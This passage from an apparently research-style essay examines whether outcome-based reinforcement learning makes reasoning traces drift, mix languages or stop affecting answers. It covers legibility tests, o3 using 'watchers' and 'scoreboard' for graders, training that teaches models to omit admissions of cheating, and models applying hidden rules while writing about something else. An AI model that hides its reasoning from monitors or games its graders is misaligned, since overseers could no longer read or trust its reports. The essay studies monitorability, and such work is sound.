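| Legibility gap, versions of similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |

The accuracy figures from before training are generous because they count a response as correct if either its first or its last answer was right. During training, only the last answer counted, and the untrained models often answered a problem, then invented and answered new ones. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop. Learning to stop accounts for about two-thirds of its improvement under RLVR. Llama and Gemma could rarely solve the problems before training and had to learn how. Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drifts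 when a task is new to a model, as a side effect of discovering new behaviour. When the model can already do the task, training just makes the successful behaviour more common.

They also tested whether the models were using their traces. When they replaced a trace with one of similar length written for a different problem, the original answer became much less probable. The answer therefore depended at least partly on the unusually worded trace, rather than being fixed before the model wrote it.

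Some of the traces use words and symbols oddly. One Llama model had to find two fewer than 25 and wrote "2 - 25 = 23". A Gemma model wrote that a girl had 100 friends when the problem gave her 50, then added 20 and reached the correct total of 120. These could be signs of drifting meaning, or just a weak model's mistakes that happened to lead to the right answer. A fine-tuned Gemma model also wrote "15 - 15 = 5".

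The experiment's main weakness is that Sullivan and Koller never scored the untrained models' traces. The gap between the fine-tuned and RLVR models could exist because RLVR made traces worse, or because fine-tuning on worked solutions made them clearer while RLVR left them unchanged. Scoring the untrained models' traces with the same test could settle this, since the test doesn't require correct answers.

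The test also measures only one part of legibility, which is how easily a reader can guess the answer. If a trace restates all the facts before calculating anything, its first half does little to help a reader guess the answer, even if a person would find the trace clear. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), one of the two studies whose design Sullivan and Koller adapted, notes that researchers define legibility inconsistently.

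The claim about new tasks is based on three models and one dataset, and Qwen differs from the other two models in more than its skill at mathematics. A better test would give the same model familiar and unfamiliar problems. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) did this in a study of which language a model reasons in. A small Qwen model trained on Korean school problems still wrote 94% of its words in Korean after 2,000 steps. When the researchers added harder problems, that share fell to 14.5%, and most of the rest was English. Harder problems can therefore make the same model switch languages, although reasoning in English is still legible.

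### Do separate runs drift the same way?

If style has no effect on success, as in the neutral case of the two-style model, separate runs should drift in different directions by chance. If one style works better, most runs should move towards it. The change from Korean to English fits the second pattern. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* found shifts towards English in several models and languages, though some combinations, such as Llama in Chinese, hardly changed. A Llama model trained on Ukrainian problems went from 83% Ukrainian words to 0.3%, while its accuracy rose from 54% to 71%. Most of the switch happened within about 150 steps, as accuracy jumped. The researchers attribute the switch to selection, in which training reinforced English because attempts that slipped into it succeeded more often.

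Sullivan and Koller found signs of the first pattern. They repeated their legibility test, this time using the four other runs of the same model trained by the same method as readers. For Llama, the gap between RLVR and fine-tuning was −0.17 with the best versions and −0.15 with versions of similar accuracy. For Gemma, it was −0.09 and −0.14. They conclude that each RLVR run developed its own way of writing, so a model trained on the same problems might not be able to monitor another's reasoning. Qwen showed the reverse, with gaps of +0.56 and +0.39.

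But the comparison with fine-tuning exaggerates the differences between RLVR runs. The fine-tuned runs all imitated the same worked solutions, so they would be expected to follow one another's reasoning. Outside readers also found the Llama and Gemma RLVR traces harder to follow, so the other runs could have had difficulty with them even if the five runs hadn't developed separate dialects. The results are evidence against a shared private code that every RLVR run of a model could read easily.

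Even clear differences between runs would not show that the drift was neutral. In the red and blue game, two codes work equally well, and reward pushes each pair strongly towards one of them. Small differences at the start decide which code wins, but selection then fixes it in place. Decay from neglect could also reduce legibility in every run while taking a different form in each, just as mutations damage different genes in separate populations.

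To distinguish between chance, side effects of training updates, and selection against clarity, researchers would need to score the legibility of the starting model's reasoning, then score many runs at several points in training. Chance would make the runs differ from one another without lowering their average legibility. If updates tend to damage clear writing as a side effect, the average would fall even where clear and unclear traces succeed equally often. A test for selection against clarity could have the same model continue from clear and unclear versions of the same partial solution, and compare how often each leads to a correct answer.

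### From small models to large ones

These experiments can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how strong it would be in a leading model. Sullivan and Koller limited traces to 256 tokens and ran RLVR for at most two passes through the problems. They acknowledge that the drift they saw was much milder than the illegible passages in some leading models' traces. Small changes could build up over a longer run, and a more capable model might be better at working with text that people can't read.

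Other differences could make large models more stable. They start out knowing English better, and in the red and blue game, reward strengthens ordinary meanings when the model starts out knowing them well enough. Large models also train on many kinds of task. In the strategy game, Jacob and colleagues had one network take commands from several others, each playing under different rules. The probability of building the wrong unit, added up over all unit types, fell from 2.98 to 1.98. This may be because a private meaning that helps under one set of rules can cause mistakes under another.

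Task difficulty can also either increase or reduce drift. Sullivan and Koller suggest that Gemma drifted less than Llama because it solved so few problems that training had few correct answers to reinforce. If they are right, drift should be greatest on tasks that a model solves often enough to learn from but not yet reliably. Developers have good reason to choose such tasks for their strongest models.

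## Has the wording of large models' reasoning drifted during training?

Reports of strange reasoning in large models tend to group together three problems with different causes. A model may mix languages, which a bilingual reader can usually still follow. It may use familiar words with unfamiliar meanings, so that its reasoning looks normal but misleads the reader. It may also repeat itself or produce gibberish, from which the reader learns almost nothing. The evidence that training shifts the meanings of words comes mainly from one OpenAI model, and researchers disagree about whether that model is typical.

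### Mixed languages

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was an early example. After training that rewarded only right answers and the required format, it wrote traces that were hard to read and occasionally mixed English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the mixing to the base model, which had learned from text in several languages, especially those two.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, counted switches between English and Chinese in several models' responses to the MATH-500 problems. They ignored formulas and other notation that both languages share. These are their results for the Chinese versions of the problems:

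| Model | Main training after pretraining | Responses with a switch | Switches per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 1.98 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation and human feedback | 8.8% | 0.36 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% | 7.22 |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR, later release | 29.2% | 6.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Imitation and human feedback | 8.4% | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR alone | 10.9% | 0.21 |
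| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR, imitation and a reward for using one language | 27.1% | 4.39 |

On the English versions, none of these models switched in more than 0.6% of responses.

The Qwen models fit the idea that RLVR encourages mixing, but the DeepSeek models don't fit it well. R1-Zero had the purest outcome-based training of the group, yet it mixed languages only slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3, and less often than R1, which DeepSeek had trained to avoid mixing. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because they always took the model's most probable next token. Models normally choose with some randomness, which gives an unlikely foreign word more chances to appear. They also call the link to RLVR preliminary, because most of these models also had other kinds of training.

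Checkpoints from a single run give more direct evidence. Li and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had first imitated R1's traces and then went through RLVR. At the start, 25% of its responses to English problems mixed languages. The share rose to 66% at step 400, 86% at step 1,200 and 100% by step 1,800. Up to step 800, the mixed responses scored 0.14 to 0.26 higher on average than the others, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. In the two-style model, an advantage of 0.01 soon outweighed chance, so gaps this large would mean that mixed language spread mainly because training selected for it, rather than through neglect.

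However, the gaps are uncertain. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/64, so each checkpoint may have had as few as 64 responses. At step 1,200 the mixed responses scored slightly worse than the others, yet mixing later took over completely.

Mixing languages can also help on some problems and hurt on others. When Li and colleagues prevented QwQ-32B-Preview from using English on Chinese problems, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, but its accuracy on questions from the Chinese college entrance examination improved. Many of the model's switches were like those bilingual people make. For instance, it tended to use the English "undefined", which is less ambiguous than the Chinese equivalents and takes one token instead of two.

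Not every model moves towards mixing languages. *x1* (2026), which presents a model that learns to adapt its reasoning language, reports that about as many responses became less mixed as became more mixed, compared with the model it started from, as we would expect if the change were neutral. The responses that became more mixed had a larger net gain, but the gains were only 0.85% against 0.11% on competition mathematics and almost equal on easier problems.

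*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that language mixing increases with task difficulty and happens mainly in the trace, while the final answer tends to stay in the language of the question. This suggests that shared weights can give the trace only limited protection. If good habits in the answer carried over fully, the trace would stay in one language too.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) reports more recent figures from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo found that 0.55% of the tokens in this model's reasoning were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words often made sense in place of English ones, but they were more common when the reasoning had broken down into repetitive loops.

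The figures come from three separate models, so they don't show a change during training. They also don't look like slow decay, since the rate fell slightly between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 and then rose 46-fold in GPT-5.3-Codex. Something specific to that model's training is a more natural explanation. The measure also misses any switch into a language that uses the Latin alphabet, such as Spanish.

### Familiar words with new meanings

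The best evidence of changing meanings comes from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined checkpoints from a stage of o3's reinforcement learning that was meant to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. They ran these checkpoints through five test scenarios, including an impossible programming task and a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and searched the traces for the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". For each use, they recorded whether the word referred to something in the scenario's story or something outside it, such as a system that might be grading the model.

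The model rarely used these words early in this stage. As training continued, it used them more often, and a larger share of them referred to graders or overseers outside the story. Other phrases became strange in more obvious ways. In a trace from late in this stage, the model wrote about possible monitors, "They can inspect vantage of conversation".

Schoen and Nitishinskaya could find words like "disclaim" and "overshadows" by comparing the traces with ordinary web text, where such words are far rarer. They found "scoreboard" and "aggregator" only through extensive reading, because a reader can't tell from the word alone that it has a new meaning. The picture-describing networks' private meaning for "Mike has a hat" was hidden in the same way.

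But a word can refer to new things more often without changing its meaning. Suppose that early in training a model uses "scoreboard" 10 times, 8 times for a scoreboard in the story and 2 times for a grader outside it. If it later writes about graders ten times as often, with the same vocabulary, it will use the word 8 times for the story and 20 times for graders. The share of uses that refer to graders rises from 20% to 71%, although only the topic has changed. The plain word "reward" followed the same pattern as the other three, which suggests that a change of topic explains at least part of the result. A better measure would be the share of all mentions of a grader in which the model called it a "scoreboard" or a "watcher" instead of something clearer.

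A change of topic can't easily explain how GPT-5 uses the word "Redwood". The evaluation group METR noticed that when GPT-5 correctly inferred that it was being tested, it sometimes attributed the test to the wrong organisation, such as the AI safety group Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think this may not be a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything connected with AI safety or evaluation. In the five scenarios it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", usually in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. A monitor who took the name literally would think the model was wrong about who was testing it. This evidence comes from a finished model, so it doesn't show when the habit arose.

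The o3 checkpoints show that wording can change a great deal during reinforcement learning, but they don't separate the effect of neglect from other causes. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe the training as focused on capabilities, but the reward may still have depended on the trace. A length penalty, for example, would favour any single word that could replace a long description. Even if the reward depended only on the answer, a short label for the grader might have spread because it helped the model score higher.

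### Repetition and gibberish

The released version of o3 sometimes repeated words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" for no apparent reason. Bronson Schoen, one of the two researchers who studied the checkpoints, thinks the repetition came almost entirely from later safety training, not from the reinforcement learning that taught the model to reason. In the safety training, OpenAI used supervised fine-tuning on traces. Traces from before that stage contain unfamiliar terms but not the extreme repetition.

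If Schoen is right, these loops are not evidence of what outcome-based reward does, and they are an exception to the rule that imitation keeps traces readable, since o3's traces apparently became harder to read after fine-tuning that applied directly to them. The effect of imitation presumably depends on how good the examples are and how well they suit the model, but OpenAI hasn't explained what went wrong.

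Some of the gibberish attributed to DeepSeek's R1 probably did not come from training. Jose's survey of illegible reasoning, one of the main sources for the claim that such text is common, ran R1 through a company called Targon. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suspected a faulty setup and, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, repeated the test through another company, Novita. In both tests R1 answered 100 difficult science questions three times each, and GPT-4o graded how illegible its reasoning was.

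| | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score (higher is worse) | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |
| Incorrect answers on questions with the least legible Targon traces | 78% | 48% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. No trace from Novita scored above 5, and the three that scored 5 were only awkward. A correctly running model shouldn't give worse answers than the same model elsewhere, so the difference in accuracy suggests a fault at Targon. Jose found this convincing and agreed that the survey did not support some of its claims. Jose also pointed out that illegible text can still help a model reach an answer, even if clear text would help it more. He thought the results for Qwen might be less affected.

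The settings that control how a model picks its words also affect how coherent its text is. A higher "temperature" makes improbable words more likely. DeepSeek lowered it from 1 to 0.7 for the second stage of R1's reinforcement learning because higher values led to incoherent text. The same network can therefore write sensible text in one test and nonsense in another, so a fair comparison between checkpoints has to use the same software and settings.

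### Is drift the default?

Schoen has argued in online discussions that outcome-based training shifts the meanings of words unless developers prevent it. Schoen expects ordinary words to acquire uses that an outsider would miss, much as hurried notes on a phone may make sense only to their writer. The claim doesn't extend to repetitive loops or an alien new language. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's poor readability would be a second example of the effect Schoen describes. Schoen gives little weight to the clear reasoning traces of other companies' models, because those companies may have put pressure on the traces during training, deliberately or not.

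Nostalgebraist and another pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, think o3 is the exception. Nostalgebraist has read traces from many families of models, including Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models, and considers them all much closer to ordinary English than o3's. Some of these models are more capable than o3 or probably went through more reinforcement learning. If outcome-based reward reliably made reasoning drift away from English, another developer who followed a simple recipe and didn't care much about style should have ended up with something like o3.

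Nostalgebraist's explanation is that the need to get right answers currently has little effect on how a model writes. The style then depends on training details and on how the model wrote at the start, and starting with a legible style may be enough to keep it legible. This resembles the neutral case of the two-style model, in which a language model that begins with 99% clear traces tends to stay close to 99%.

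1a3orn emphasises the text a model imitates before reinforcement learning, and regards o3's oddities as a fault that better training would remove. 1a3orn thinks the clipped shorthand in the traces of DeepSeek's V3.2 model comes from human notes. The stray Chinese phrases in those traces sometimes contain a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one, a mistake people make when they type Chinese phonetically. A model doesn't type, so it must have learned the mistake from human writing. The mistake would serve no purpose in a private code developed for efficiency.

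Part of the disagreement is about how much change counts as drift. 1a3orn considers calling a grader a "watcher" to be jargon, far from a new language. Schoen agrees that it isn't a new language but thinks such wording can still defeat a monitor. These positions are compatible, because traces can be recognisably English, borrow heavily from human notes, and still use a few important words in a way that hides what the model is doing.

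### Hidden pressure on traces

Schoen's doubt about other companies' models has some support. *DeepSeek-R1* states that the harmlessness reward was based on R1's whole response, including the trace, although the helpfulness reward was based only on the final summary. R1 had also been trained to imitate readable examples before its reinforcement learning. Its clear traces therefore can't show what happens to traces that training doesn't directly shape.

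Anthropic's risk update on Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) discloses a technical error that put pressure on the model's traces by giving the reward code access to them in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected training on office work, on using software through its graphical interface, and on a small set of science and mathematics tasks. It also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In some cases the traces reached preference models, networks that score how good a response is. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

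*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a forum post, lists two further cases. An earlier error exposed traces to graders in far fewer of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Graders also saw Claude Opus 4's traces, apparently because Anthropic had not been clear about whether it wanted to avoid this.

Showing a trace to a grader changes the model only if the trace's contents affect the score. One commenter argued that they wouldn't on tasks like these, where the score depends only on whether the model completed the work. The post's authors replied that a preference model, even without being told to, would probably mark down a trace that announced an intention to cheat.

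Even a small dependence of reward on clarity could be enough to keep traces clear. Suppose graders took ten percentage points off for an unclear trace, but saw only 8% of traces. Clear traces would then have an average advantage of 0.8 points across all episodes. In the two-style model, with half the traces clear at the start and 64 attempts per step, this advantage would outweigh chance after about 240 steps. But the same arithmetic applies to anything else the graders penalized. If they took off points for admissions of cheating, training would teach the model to leave them out, and its traces could become less informative while remaining legible.

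One of the post's authors guesses that these accidents were not the main pressure on Claude's traces. The author suggests that Claude doesn't separate its reasoning sharply from its answers and sometimes reasons in the answer itself, so training on answers also shapes the traces, which would be another effect of shared weights.

Models also inherit habits from their predecessors. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic had it imitate transcripts from older Claude models. Those models had learned from still older ones in the same way, going back to some that had "some incentives to minimize harmful content in reasoning strings". The effects of grading reasoning traces can therefore persist for several generations of models after a company stops doing it.

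Models can inherit their style from earlier models, which complicates the evidence both for and against drift. 1a3orn suspects that GPT-5 writes like o3 because OpenAI trained it partly on o3's traces. If so, the two models are not independent examples of drift. Biologists have the same difficulty when related species share a trait, since the species may all have inherited it from one ancestor. Several Claude models that reason in clear prose may also get their clarity from one episode of training years earlier, so they can't be counted as separate cases of clarity surviving outcome-based reward.

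Whatever makes Mythos Preview's traces clear, the words in them seem to have their ordinary meanings. Anthropic reports that when it replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model solved them just as well. If important words had acquired private meanings, a paraphrase would probably have lost them. But the test covered only mathematics, and the shifted words in o3's traces were about graders and oversight.

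### What each view would rule out

Nostalgebraist complains that Schoen's position is hard to test. Strange traces support the claim that drift is the default, while clear traces may be the result of pressure from the developer that outsiders can't see. This criticism is fair when the argument is applied to finished models, but the claim is still testable. If a model went through as much outcome-only training as o3, with nothing in the process rewarding clear traces, and its words kept their ordinary meanings, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

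The opposing view, that style depends on messy details, has a similar weakness, because it fits o3, Claude and almost any other model. Evidence could count against the more specific claim that a good start may suffice. If several developers began with models that wrote clearly, trained them on outcomes alone, and found that the meanings of words shifted in nearly every run, that would show that a good start doesn't usually protect a model.

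Until someone runs such tests, the strength of the existing evidence depends on how common hidden pressure is. A simple calculation shows how much. Suppose that pressure on traces always keeps them clear. Compare two hypotheses about models without such pressure: that 90% of them drift, or that 20% do. If half of all model families have had pressure, the probability that a family has clear traces is

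- **if drift is the default:** 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55
- **if drift is the exception:** 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90

Each family whose reasoning stayed clear then multiplies the odds that drift is the default by 0.55 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.61. A family that drifted, such as o3's, multiplies those odds by 0.45 ÷ 0.10, or 4.5.

| Evidence | If half of families had pressure | If 95% had pressure |
|---|---|---|
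| Five families with clear traces | 12 to 1 against default drift | 1.2 to 1 against |
| The same five, and one that drifted | 2.6 to 1 against | 3.8 to 1 in favour |

The same observations can thus support either side. Clear traces from many companies are some evidence even when their training is secret, as Nostalgebraist argues, but they are very weak evidence if nearly every company has shaped its traces, as Schoen argues. The calculation also gives too much weight to the model families with clear traces, because it treats them as independent, and companies may train on one another's published traces.

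Developers could narrow this down without new training runs. For each model, they could disclose whether any grader saw its traces, which older models' traces it was trained to imitate, and whether the reward penalised length. They could also publish a random sample of traces from checkpoints before and after each training stage. Outsiders could then repeat the o3 analysis on other models and check whether the words models use for graders and overseers change during reinforcement learning or were already strange when it began.

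## Does outcome-only reward make answers depend less on the written reasoning?

A trace can remain readable after it has stopped contributing to the answer. After outcome-only training on a number puzzle called futoshiki, one small Llama model wrote only "reasoning process here" as its trace, a placeholder it had copied from its instructions. The phrase is legible but contains no reasoning, so a test of legibility alone could miss the change.

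### Measuring whether a trace does any work

Qinan Yu and colleagues at Stanford, who reported the futoshiki case in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, use two measures. Causal importance is how much the model's answer depends on its trace. They cut the trace off after each token, force the model to answer at once, and record the probability p_k that it gives the same answer as it did after the full trace. For a trace of T tokens,

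causal importance = average of JS(p_k, p_T) over k = 1, …, T

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

JS(p, q) = H((p + q) ÷ 2) − (H(p) + H(q)) ÷ 2, where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

It is 0 when the probabilities are equal and never exceeds about 0.69. Suppose two models solve 17 × 24, and we cut each trace at only four points:

| Probability of answering 408 | After a quarter | After half | After three quarters | After all of it | Causal importance |
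|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model works out the answer in its trace | 5% | 10% | 50% | 98% | 0.30 |
| Model has the answer from the start | 95% | 96% | 97% | 98% | 0.001 |

A model that finds the answer early in its trace and spends the rest checking it will score low even if it needed the first part, so a low score doesn't always mean that the whole trace is unused.

Sufficiency is how well a reader can recover the answer from the trace alone. Yu and colleagues delete the answer wherever it appears in the trace, then have another model, GPT-4o-mini, work out an answer from what is left, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If the question is 17 × 24, the trace "17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, so add them" should score 1, because the reader gets 408 with or without the question. A trace that says only "Split the second number,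 multiply, then add" should score 0, because it doesn't include the numbers to multiply.

Causal importance is evidence about faithfulness, and sufficiency is closer to legibility. Neither shows that the steps are valid.

### Forty tasks

Yu and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 puzzles and exercises, with 20,000 examples of each. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Chance alone would produce about as many declines, so outcome-only training had no general tendency to make answers depend less on the written reasoning.

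The results varied greatly by task, however. Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. Tasks that started with higher values on either measure also tended to end with higher values, with rank correlations of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. The traces gained concrete calculations on geometry problems but shrank to vague plans on matrix puzzles, even as accuracy on those puzzles improved.

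To test whether the model needed its traces, Yu and colleagues trained it again on the same tasks but made it answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the version that wrote traces was on average 5 points less accurate than the version that didn't. Where at least one measure had ended higher, it was 18 points more accurate. The model apparently stopped using its traces on tasks it could learn without them.

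Written steps could still have helped on some of those tasks. After the model learned to imitate a small set of worked traces, its accuracy rose on eight of the tasks and its answers depended more on its traces. It had probably failed to find useful steps by itself, and selection can't preserve a useful way of reasoning that a model hardly ever produces.

These idle traces also allow a rough check on whether neglect damages language. Most of those that Yu and colleagues print are fluent, such as one that restates the rules of sudoku. One exception, from outcome-only training on counting the 1s in a binary number, included the phrase "encoding and about, elsewhere as it were", which neglect could have produced. Written reasoning can evidently stay readable after it stops being useful, at least over training runs of this length.

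### Reasoning left over from training

In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Caleb Biddulph argues that a model can keep writing text it doesn't use because training reinforces text that accompanied a reward, whether or not the text helped to earn it. This is the hitchhiking mechanism applied to whole passages of reasoning.

Biddulph's example is the model that learned to approve or reject loans by a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. Early in training it sometimes approves a Canadian by luck, and the reward reinforces whatever it wrote beforehand, perhaps a paragraph about the applicant's savings. A trace that mentions nationality makes the right decision more likely, so training favours it at first. But the network is also learning to apply the rule without writing it down. Once it can do that, traces that mention nationality get no more reward than traces that don't, and their share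 stops changing.

When Andy Arditi made this model answer without reasoning first, it still followed the rule 74% to 81% of the time, depending on the prompt. But if guessing would follow the rule half the time, the model kept only 48% to 63% of its usual advantage over guessing. The unfamiliar format or the missing reasoning could have caused the loss. Giving the model reasoning written for a different applicant would keep the format familiar and remove only the relevant content.

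Arditi and colleagues found better support for the account when they varied the hidden rule. Training tended to make the traces mention an attribute more if considering it led the untrained model towards right answers, and less if it led towards wrong ones. For instance, a model that brings up income will usually favour applicants with higher incomes, so under a rule that approves only applicants with a negative income, traces that ignore or play down income do better. The trained model then follows a rule about income while writing about something else, because training selected against mentioning income rather than merely failing to reward it.

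### Why faithfulness might level off

In an early study, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans found that reasoning models were more faithful than ordinary ones. They tested whether traces acknowledged cues in the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer C. They suggest that discussing a cue helps a model decide how much weight to give it. If so, outcome-only reward would favour mentioning the cue.

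Later in 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that this kind of improvement soon stops. They leaked answers to multiple-choice questions into a model's prompt and measured how often the model admitted in its trace to using them. With outcome-based training, the rate rose at first but levelled off well short of full disclosure. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites this as evidence that more reinforcement learning won't make traces reliably faithful.

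Biddulph's account can explain both the rise and the plateau. Suppose the two styles in the two-style model are traces that mention the hidden rule and traces that don't. At the start, 10% mention it, and mentioning it raises the success rate by 40 points. This advantage shrinks as the network learns to apply the rule directly. With a step size of 1, the share of traces that mention the rule rises and then levels off, at about 18% if the advantage halves every 10 steps, about 40% if it halves every 20, and about 86% if it halves every 40. The faster the network learns to do without the written step, the lower the final share.

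In this model, faithfulness stops improving but doesn't decline. A decline would need another cause, such as a length penalty. One commenter on Biddulph's post expected such a penalty to remove most leftover reasoning, and Biddulph agreed.

### Planting mistakes in the reasoning

Several researchers have put mistakes into models' written reasoning. If a model uses what it has written, a mistake there should often lead to a wrong answer.

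Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step of a correct solution, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the altered step led to a wrong answer 41% of the time for Google's Gemma, 66% for Llama and 17% for a small reasoning model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's output. Jia and Mu credit reinforcement learning for the lower figure, but the small model had no reinforcement learning of its own. They also altered the solution that this model writes after its reasoning trace, by which time it may already have had the answer.

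A model that avoids the planted mistake may have ignored the altered step, or it may have read the step and corrected it. Jia and Mu had another model sort these cases, and the share it classed as ignoring the step ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions they gave it. Avoiding the mistake is therefore weak evidence that the answer doesn't depend on the written reasoning.

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) better isolated the effect of training by comparing versions of the same model. They started each trace with a flawed argument for a wrong answer. They counted a response as faithful if the argument changed the model's reasoning or answer, and if the model explained every change of position, both with the argument and without it.

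| Training after pretraining | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 58.7% | Not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Reinforcement learning lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points in models that had first been fine-tuned, but hardly changed it in the one model that had not. Each version was scored only on problems where it initially disagreed with a flawed argument, so the versions were not compared on identical problems.

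Across the 12 models in their main test, most failures came from unexplained changes of position rather than from the flawed argument having no influence. Often the model followed the argument for a while and then gave the right answer. Outcome-only reward favours recovering from a mistake, whether or not the model mentions the mistake. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in models that answer questions about pictures. As reinforcement learning continued, accuracy rose, but the final answer agreed less often with the conclusion of the written reasoning.

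Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, conclude by contrast that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models use their written steps. They deleted one sentence of reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed. On school mathematics, it changed 88% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini, 9% for GPT-5.4 and 5% for a version of Claude Opus 4.6. However, Claude Opus 4.6 had also gone through reinforcement learning, and they classified Grok-4 as lacking it partly because of how it behaved in their test. A simpler explanation is that the strongest models don't need written steps for school mathematics.

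### Better traces that matter less

*Of Chains and Gains* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) directly compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The models look at a photograph, write a trace about its quality and then score the photograph. Training rewarded scores that matched people's ratings, or that ranked pairs of images as people did, but never graded the content of the trace.

The researchers replaced each trace with one that the same model had written for another image, with meaningless filler of the same length, or with the untrained model's trace for the same image. The figures are rank correlations between the model's scores and people's ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement:

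| Model | Own trace | Another image's trace | Filler | Untrained model's trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 | – |
| 7B, rewarded for scores | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 7B, rewarded for rankings | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 32B, untrained | 0.58 | −0.04 | 0.59 | – |
| 32B, rewarded for scores | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

When given the wrong trace, the untrained models rated the image the trace described instead of the one they were shown. After training, the 7B models (those with 7 billion parameters) almost ignored the wrong trace, while the 32B model still largely followed it. By this test, outcome-based reward made answers depend less on the written reasoning.

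Yet the traces became more informative. When the untrained 7B model received traces from the trained versions, its correlation rose from 0.60 to between 0.86 and 0.88. Training had improved both the written description of the image and the network's direct judgement of it, and either was enough for a good score. The trained model therefore depended less on its traces, even though a monitor could learn more from them.

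Even the untrained models scored as well with filler as with their own traces, so they hadn't needed what they wrote, though another image's trace could mislead them. The trained 32B model also did worse with the untrained model's traces than with filler. A trace can therefore influence an answer without improving it. Training reduced the influence of traces on a task where the models' own traces had been of little use to begin with. Judging a photograph may not require written steps.

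Filler is a useful control for other experiments too. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for depending on its reasoning didn't make the reasoning more faithful, apparently because a model can come to depend on having some text in the reasoning space without depending on what the text says. Cutting a trace short, as Yu and colleagues do, removes both the content and the space, so a high causal importance score could partly reflect the loss of the space.

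### When a task needs written steps

How much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning varies more consistently with how hard the task is for that model than with the type of training. When Jia and Mu changed a number in Gemma's written reasoning, the answer was wrong 4% of the time on school mathematics and 65% of the time on harder arithmetic with many steps. For Llama, the figures were about 12% and 78%.

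Yu and colleagues saw the same thing during training. On hard competition math problems, outcome-only reward raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. When a model needs to write out steps to reach the answer, rewarding the answer also selects for useful steps.

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, proved that rewarding only the final answer can teach a simplified transformer to write out its reasoning. The model sees the links of two chains in scrambled order and has to name the last point of the chain that contains a given starting point. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can reliably do this in one step when the chains are long enough. The model learned to write out the chain one point at a time, but only if training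 included enough easy examples that started near the end of a chain. Without them, even an extremely long training run would barely change what the model writes when the chains are long.

This protection can fade as a model improves. A problem that once needed ten written steps may later need two, and the other eight then lose their selective advantage. Adding harder problems renews the selection, but only for the steps those problems require. If a model comes to solve everything it trains on, it may stop changing altogether, unlike an unused gene, which keeps collecting mutations. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a small transformer that already solved its training task perfectly. Every attempt earned the same reward, so no attempt had an advantage and the model did not change.

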